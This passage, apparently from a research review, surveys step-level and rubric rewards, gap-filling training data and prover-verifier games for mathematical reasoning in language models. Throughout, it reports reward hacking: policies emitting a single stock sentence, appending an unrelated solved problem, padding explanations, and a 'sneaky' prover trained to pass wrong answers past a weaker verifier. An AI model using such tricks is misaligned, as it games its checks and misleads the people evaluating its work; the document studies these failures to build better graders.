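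The Qwen policy ended up giving the same response every time: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so it passes a test that checks only for errors. A PRM that estimates the chance of success is less likely to reward it, because a weak model that has written only an opening line will probably still fail an AIME problem. But if that PRM learns to recognise likely successes by their appearance, a policy can copy that appearance without doing the mathematics.

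The experiment was small. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so an accuracy of 3–4% means about one right answer. A policy this weak might have learned little from any reward, and Tiwari and colleagues don't report a run with answer rewards for comparison. Their results show that a PRM's reward can rise almost to its maximum without any real gain in accuracy, but a stronger policy on easier problems might not do as badly.

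### Keeping the answer check

Other researchers have trained successfully with step rewards, usually by also checking the final answer. *PRPO* (2026) used the same Qwen PRM, but added a reward of 1 or −1 for the final answer and a penalty for long responses. A 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained this way reached 64.4% accuracy, so it evidently didn't collapse into writing a single sentence.

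Checking answers on even a few problems can help. Cheng and colleagues got their best result, an average of 53.3%, by using the PRM on all the training problems and checking answers on a tenth of them. This was 5 points better than training on answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from one benchmark with only 40 problems. For two other models, the gains were 3.8 and 2.7 points.

An answer check can itself reward bad text. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in one run, the policy began to write long, repetitive responses that still had the right answer. The answer check passed them, the PRM didn't penalize them, and training collapsed within five updates.

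*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the PRM's scores only for comparisons. It corrects for the PRM's tendency to score wrong solutions too highly as a group, so that a wrong solution doesn't get a high reward just for being fluent. It also gives less weight to unstable step scores. The method improved accuracy on several maths benchmarks, but it still depends on the PRM ranking solutions sensibly.

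Step rewards may also be more useful early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes video-editing agents that earned process rewards for inspecting footage and reflecting on their work. When the weight on those rewards stayed fixed, the agents kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem.

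The gains can be larger on harder problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that adding process verification to the answer reward raised first-attempt accuracy by 4–5% on problems that needed 15 to 20 operations.

### Retraining the grader

A PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's writing moves away from the solutions the PRM was trained on. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the reward from a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts kept rising during the agent's training, while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers suggest that the policy had drifted too far or that the PRM was trained on too few rollouts.

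One remedy is to keep training the PRM on the policy's latest solutions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes one such method, Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, in which the step scores come from a model that learns during training from whether the final answers are right. This method needs no new step labels, but it still requires the extra computation that DeepSeek complained about. In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 48.9% and their own answer-only model averaged 48.3%, so the benefit isn't obvious.

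### Graders that explain their verdicts

Rahman and colleagues had more success with a grader that writes a reason for each step's verdict before deciding whether the answer is correct. To label its training data without known answers, they had another model check each solution 16 times and took the majority vote on each step. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on this grader's final verdict averaged 47.4% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on known answers. The lead held when scores were averaged over 16 attempts per problem, at 45.2% against 41.4%. Training with a grader that judged the steps without writing reasons gave 44.1%.

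The policy fooled the grader even though the grader wrote out its reasons. In early runs, the policy attempted the assigned problem, then added and solved an unrelated one that it already knew how to solve. The grader gave full marks for the added solution, and accuracy on the benchmarks fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by giving no reward unless the response had exactly one final answer and nothing after it.

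A grader can also run code to check a step, as in Zhao, Liu and colleagues' *GenPRM* (2026). Their 7-billion-parameter grader outperformed Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM on ProcessBench. They tested it on choosing and correcting solutions rather than as a training reward, so it may have weaknesses that would appear only when a policy is trained against it.

### Testing a grader before training

Researchers can look for some of these weaknesses before training. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task where a program can compute the true score exactly. In the task, a model has to explain why a computer system allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered, such as the user's role.

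One grader checked only whether the named features were enough to settle the decision, so a model could score well by naming nearly all of them. Before it was used in training, the grader compared pairs of explanations, some of them padded, and rated the worse one higher 20.8% of the time. A 4-billion-parameter model trained against it learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three settled the decision. By the end of training, the grader's average score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

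A language model used as the grader preferred the worse explanation only 9% of the time and tended to score slightly too low. Training against it gave a true score of 0.865. Across their experiments, when graders had the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored too generously did more damage than those that scored too harshly. The harm from padding was much smaller when they repeated the training with other software and models, and they couldn't explain why.

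## What do models learn when skipped steps are penalised or filled in?

A model trained only on final answers has no step grader to exploit. But it gets the same reward for an unexplained jump to the right answer as for a careful derivation, so training gives it no incentive to explain its reasoning.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open 4-billion-parameter model, with a reward of 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. They then collected 680 of its solutions to 170 problems, mostly from competitions. Four annotators looked for solutions that had the right answer but unsound reasoning, and recorded six kinds of fault.

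| Fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected precondition | Divides by x without checking that x isn't 0 (the solution happens to be x = 2) | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancels the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests n = 1, 2 and 3, then states the rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle step | Writes the correct x = 1003 after some confused working, with no justification | 21 |
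| Unverified assumption | Assumes that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be the case that matters | 18 |
| Irrelevant error | Finds x = −5 instead of 5, but the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

Some of these faults are gaps that a careful reader could fill, such as the missing check that x isn't 0. Others are errors. In one problem, each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it started. The model undid six operations but counted each as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds. Its answer was still right, because two rounds bring any point back to where it was.

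Miracle steps are the most puzzling, because the correct result seems to come from nowhere. Mang and colleagues made the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most probable answers. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and for 63% of the problems with other faults. So the model often has some access to the answer before it reasons, and can jump to it when its derivation fails.

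Mang and colleagues think memorised answers are probably part of the explanation, though they accept that the evidence is only correlational. I'm cautious too. The annotators found only 21 miracle steps, so some of the difference could be chance. Some of the guesses also don't look like memories. For a problem with the answer 540, they included 480, 600, 900 and 1,440, which could just as well be informed estimates.

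Stronger models of the time had the same problem, though less often. Mang and colleagues picked 32 questions that their model had answered correctly only by unsound reasoning. The annotators found unsound reasoning in 4 of GPT-5's 29 correct answers to these questions and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The second figure may be too high because o4-mini's solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes couldn't tell how it had reached the answer.

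### A rubric for every problem

To discourage these faults, Mang and colleagues replaced the answer check with a grader that marks the whole solution out of 10. They built it in three stages:

1. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each training problem. The example in its instructions gives 1 point for stating a strategy, 6 for the calculations and 3 for drawing the conclusion properly. Rubrics had to accept any valid method, but they also had to require explicit links between steps. The researchers dropped problems that Gemini itself got wrong.
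2. Gemini used the rubrics to score solutions of varying quality.
3. The researchers trained another 4-billion-parameter model to predict Gemini's scores. As with DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier, the reward was higher the closer the prediction came.

They then trained the original model again, on the same 9,000 or so problems, with this grader's score as the reward.

The main measure was verified success, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. On the 2024 AIME, it rose from 26.7% with answer rewards to 62.6% with rubric rewards (about 8 and 19 of the 30 problems). Counting only final answers, success rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. These figures measure what the model can do occasionally, which is quite different from how it would do on a single attempt.

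The mix of faults also changed. Miracle steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50, and neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113. Irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute this rise to longer solutions, which give more chances for small slips. On the reflection problem, for example, the newly trained model worked out that two rounds return the point to its start, then miscalculated a point in an unnecessary final check.

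The 71% excludes solutions that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, but full marks don't guarantee sound reasoning. In a separate test of the trained grader, 17.6% of the solutions that reached the right answer and scored 10 out of 10 were unsound.

Gemini was also used to judge which reasoning was sound in the main results. When human annotators checked a sample, they accepted 93 of the 388 solutions that Gemini had flagged, so it was often too strict, about equally with both versions of the model. The annotators rejected only 9 of the 471 solutions that Gemini had passed. Of those 9, 8 came from the answer-trained model, so these mistakes would probably make the improvement look smaller.

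The cause of the improvement is less clear. Gemini wrote the rubrics and supplied the scores, so the small model may have benefited mainly from a much stronger teacher. Mang and colleagues didn't test Gemini as a grader without rubrics, which they say would have cost too much. The rubrics penalise both false and missing steps, so we can't tell from the result how much the penalty for missing steps contributed. A run with an 8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends.

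### Writing the missing steps into the training data

Another approach is to keep the reward unchanged and repair the solutions that a model learns to imitate. People who write solutions for textbooks and competitions often omit steps they find obvious, and these solutions end up in training data.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) first tests how much omissions matter. The researchers deleted random steps from MetaMathQA, a set of worked solutions, but always kept the last step of each solution. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the shortened solutions and tested the model on grade-school problems.

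| Steps deleted from each solution | Accuracy after 200 updates |
|---|---|
| None | 67.6% |
| 1 | 62.8% |
| 2 | 60.4% |
| 3 | 39.8% |
| All but the last | 13.7% |

Training on incomplete solutions clearly hurt performance. The exact figures are noisy, since accuracy with three steps deleted varied between 27% and 48% over the second half of training. Deleting steps at random is also harsher than the way an expert skips them, because it can remove the one step a reader couldn't reconstruct.

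To find and fill gaps in existing data, the researchers took complete solutions, deleted one to three steps from most of them, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to locate the gaps and write the missing steps back in. They left a fifth of the examples intact so that the model would also learn not to add steps to a complete solution. On held-out solutions, about 78% of the places it identified were real gaps.

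They used this gap-filler on MetaMathQA and the larger NuminaMath, then trained two other models on the original and expanded versions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last column gives the accuracy when a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters and no special training filled the gaps instead.

| Model and data | Original | Trained gap-filler | General model as gap-filler |
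|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | 33.1% | 34.4% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, NuminaMath | 43.9% | 49.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MetaMathQA | 42.6% | 45.9% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, NuminaMath | 52.9% | 56.3% | 54.4% |

The advantage remained after reinforcement learning on final answers. The Qwen model first trained on the expanded NuminaMath averaged 64.0%, compared with 60.9% for the one first trained on the original.

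Added steps didn't always help. The general model's steps lowered Llama's average on MetaMathQA by 2 points, though the average would have risen slightly without one 40-problem benchmark, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 2.5%. The trained gap-filler's steps also lowered the Qwen model's score on FOLIO, a logic test, from 74.1% to 71.1%, though its average over five such tests rose by a point.

The placement of the new steps affected the results. When the researchers added steps at randomly chosen places in NuminaMath, the Qwen model gained 0.6 points on average instead of 3.4, and did worse on three of the six benchmarks. But with Llama, randomly placed steps raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one olympiad benchmark, more than the targeted steps did. So some of the benefit probably comes from training on more worked text, whether or not it fills a gap.

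Nobody checked all the added steps for correctness. One of Qwen's PRMs scored about 2% of the steps added to NuminaMath below 0.1 out of 1. Accuracy fell from 56.3% to 55.0% when these were removed, perhaps because the PRM was wrong about many of them, or perhaps just by chance.

### Teaching a model to skip

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?* that training a model to skip steps can improve it, despite the apparent harm of missing steps. They used three artificial tasks in which every step is easy to define: algebra with unfamiliar symbols, addition of long numbers, and working out which way someone faces after a series of turns.

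In ordinary notation, one of the algebra problems looks like this:

$$A \cdot B \cdot x \cdot C - \frac{D}{F} = 0$$

A full solution moves D/F to the other side, then divides by C, by A and by B on separate lines. A shorter one does all three divisions at once.

Liu and colleagues first trained a model to solve problems in a stated number of steps. They then asked it to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps than the full solution, kept the shorter solutions that had the right answer, mixed them with the full ones and trained the model again. At first only 8% of the algebra solutions with one step fewer were right, but after several rounds over 90% of the shortened solutions were. For addition and directions, the models couldn't shorten solutions on request, so the researchers supplied some shortened examples to start with.

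Finally, they trained models on the mixed data without mentioning the number of steps, and tested them on problems much harder than the training problems. For example, the training sums had numbers of up to three digits, and the hardest test sums had two numbers of four to seven digits. The table gives accuracy on the hardest problems.

| Task | Llama 2 7B, full solutions only | Llama 2 7B, mixed | Phi-3-mini, full solutions only | Phi-3-mini, mixed |
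|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 7.94% | 8.10% | 4.05% | 11.13% |
| Addition | 0.00% | 4.75% | 5.39% | 14.98% |
| Directions | 42.00% | 51.80% | 62.67% | 73.87% |

The models usually took fewer steps too. On the hardest sums, Phi-3-mini's average fell from 5.4 steps to 2.6, because it had learned to add several digits at a time. Extra training on full solutions alone didn't have the same effect. With about the same number of updates on the directions task, Llama 2 reached 34.8% when trained on full solutions alone and 56.2% when trained on the mixed data.

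This doesn't really contradict *Mind the Gap*, which deleted steps regardless of whether the model needed them. Liu and colleagues kept only shortcuts that the model had taken itself and that led to the right answer. They also kept the full solutions in the training data, so the model still saw every step written out. In Fallis's terms, these shortcuts are more like enthymematic gaps, where the writer could supply the missing steps, although a right answer is only indirect evidence that the model could do so. The directions task has few possible answers, so a bad shortcut could easily reach the right one by luck.

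Even the improved models got most of the hardest algebra and addition problems wrong. In an ordinary proof, it is far less clear what counts as one step and whether a shortcut works. The models learned to skip routine operations, which falls far short of knowing when a reader will accept "p squared is even, so p is even".

### Writing for a weaker checker

Whether a gap matters can also depend on who checks the solution. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a model to write solutions that a much weaker model could check. They did not define a gap, and the training rewarded whole solutions rather than individual steps.

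The strong model, the prover, solves grade-school problems in one of two roles. It earns a high reward for convincing the weak model, the verifier, of a right answer in the helpful role or a wrong answer in the sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrain the verifier on a mixture that includes the latest solutions, so that old tricks stop working. In most of the experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

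Kirchner and colleagues also tested whether people could check the solutions. They gave 75 people 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and collected 15,983 judgements. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports that people made nearly twice as many errors judging the prover's solutions after it was trained only on final answers as they did before that training. The prover had begun to solve each problem in several ways, and its text later became largely unintelligible even though its answers were still right.

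People judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately after training as before. But this training raised the prover's accuracy only half as much as training on answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the accuracies at about 60% and 80%, respectively.

OpenAI's sample solutions suggest that training made the prover's reasoning more explicit. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. Before training, the prover gave Shawna's age as 3² = 9 and her father's as 9 × 5 = 45. After training, it stated each relationship from the problem before using it. PRMBench might penalise some of these statements as redundant, but they show a hurried reader where each number comes from.

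The verifier had to be smaller than the prover, but not too much smaller. When it had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable, and one sample solution opens with a long string of sentences about defining "useful concepts". When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to follow. Kirchner and colleagues think that a very weak verifier may be unable to check anything, while the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

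In an earlier pilot with ten people, the sneaky prover's errors also seemed to become harder to spot. The participants saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected the result. The main test is stronger evidence, but it covers only easy problems. Someone with 45 seconds and no paper may also prefer a different level of detail from someone reading a proof carefully.

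Kirchner and colleagues suggested that separating solving a problem from explaining it might avoid the loss of accuracy. Kim and Lee tried this by training one model, the solver, to get right answers, then training a second, the translator, to rewrite its solutions for a weaker verifier without changing the answer. On grade-school problems, the solver scored 57.0%, the translator 56.9%, and a single prover trained in the ordinary game 22.3%.

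Kim and Lee found the rewritten solutions shorter and more structured, but didn't test them on people. Their method also requires only that the translator keep the solver's answer. If the solver reached that answer by a miracle step, the translator could write a sound derivation that the solver never used. That wouldn't matter to a reader who only wants to check the answer, but it would hide the fault from someone who wants to know how the solver reasons.

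### Changing only the rule for gaps

None of these experiments varies only how strictly a grader treats gaps. The rubric rewards also penalise false steps, *Mind the Gap* and Liu and colleagues change the training data, and the prover-verifier games change the whole training procedure. Qu and colleagues, who trained QED-Nano, did compare strict and lenient grading prompts, but they compared them on finished proofs to choose one prompt for training.

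A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on the same proof problems, using the same judgements of every step. A grader would mark each step as unsound, sound but missing a reason, or fully justified. The reward for a proof could then be

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any step is unsound} \\ 1 - \lambda & \text{if every step is sound but some lack a reason} \\ 1 & \text{if every step is fully justified} \end{cases}$$

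Only λ would change between runs. With λ = 0 the grader ignores gaps, and with λ = 1 it treats them like errors. A proof that √2 is irrational would earn 1 in the first run and 0 in the second if it left step 4 unexplained.

The experimenters would need to limit the size of gaps in every run. Otherwise, with λ = 0, a model could earn full marks by stating the theorem it was asked to prove, because the statement is true. For example, they could give no reward for any gap that a trained reader can't fill within a minute, and apply λ only to smaller gaps.

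Strict grading also makes rewards rarer, which could slow learning for reasons unrelated to gaps. Suppose 20% of a model's proofs are sound, and a tenth of those are fully justified. In eight attempts at a problem, the chance of at least one reward is 83% with λ = 0 but only 15% with λ = 1. Researchers would therefore need to compare the runs after similar numbers of rewarded attempts as well as after equal amounts of training.

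A strict grader will probably also lead to longer proofs, and writing more may help a model reason even if the extra lines don't justify anything. To control for length, a further run could use the lenient grader but encourage proofs as long as the strict run's, with a check for padding. Each version would also need several runs, since many of the gains in this area are only a few points.

Human markers who don't know which run a proof came from should judge whether it is sound and how long it takes to check. They should also ask the model to justify each step it left unexplained. A model that writes "p squared is even, so p is even" should be able to justify this by showing that odd numbers have odd squares, and to explain why the same argument fails for "p squared is divisible by 4, so p is divisible by 4". If models trained with λ = 0 do this as well as those trained with λ = 1, the lenient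 grader has taught them to leave out only steps they can justify. If they do worse, it has rewarded them for skipping steps they can't.
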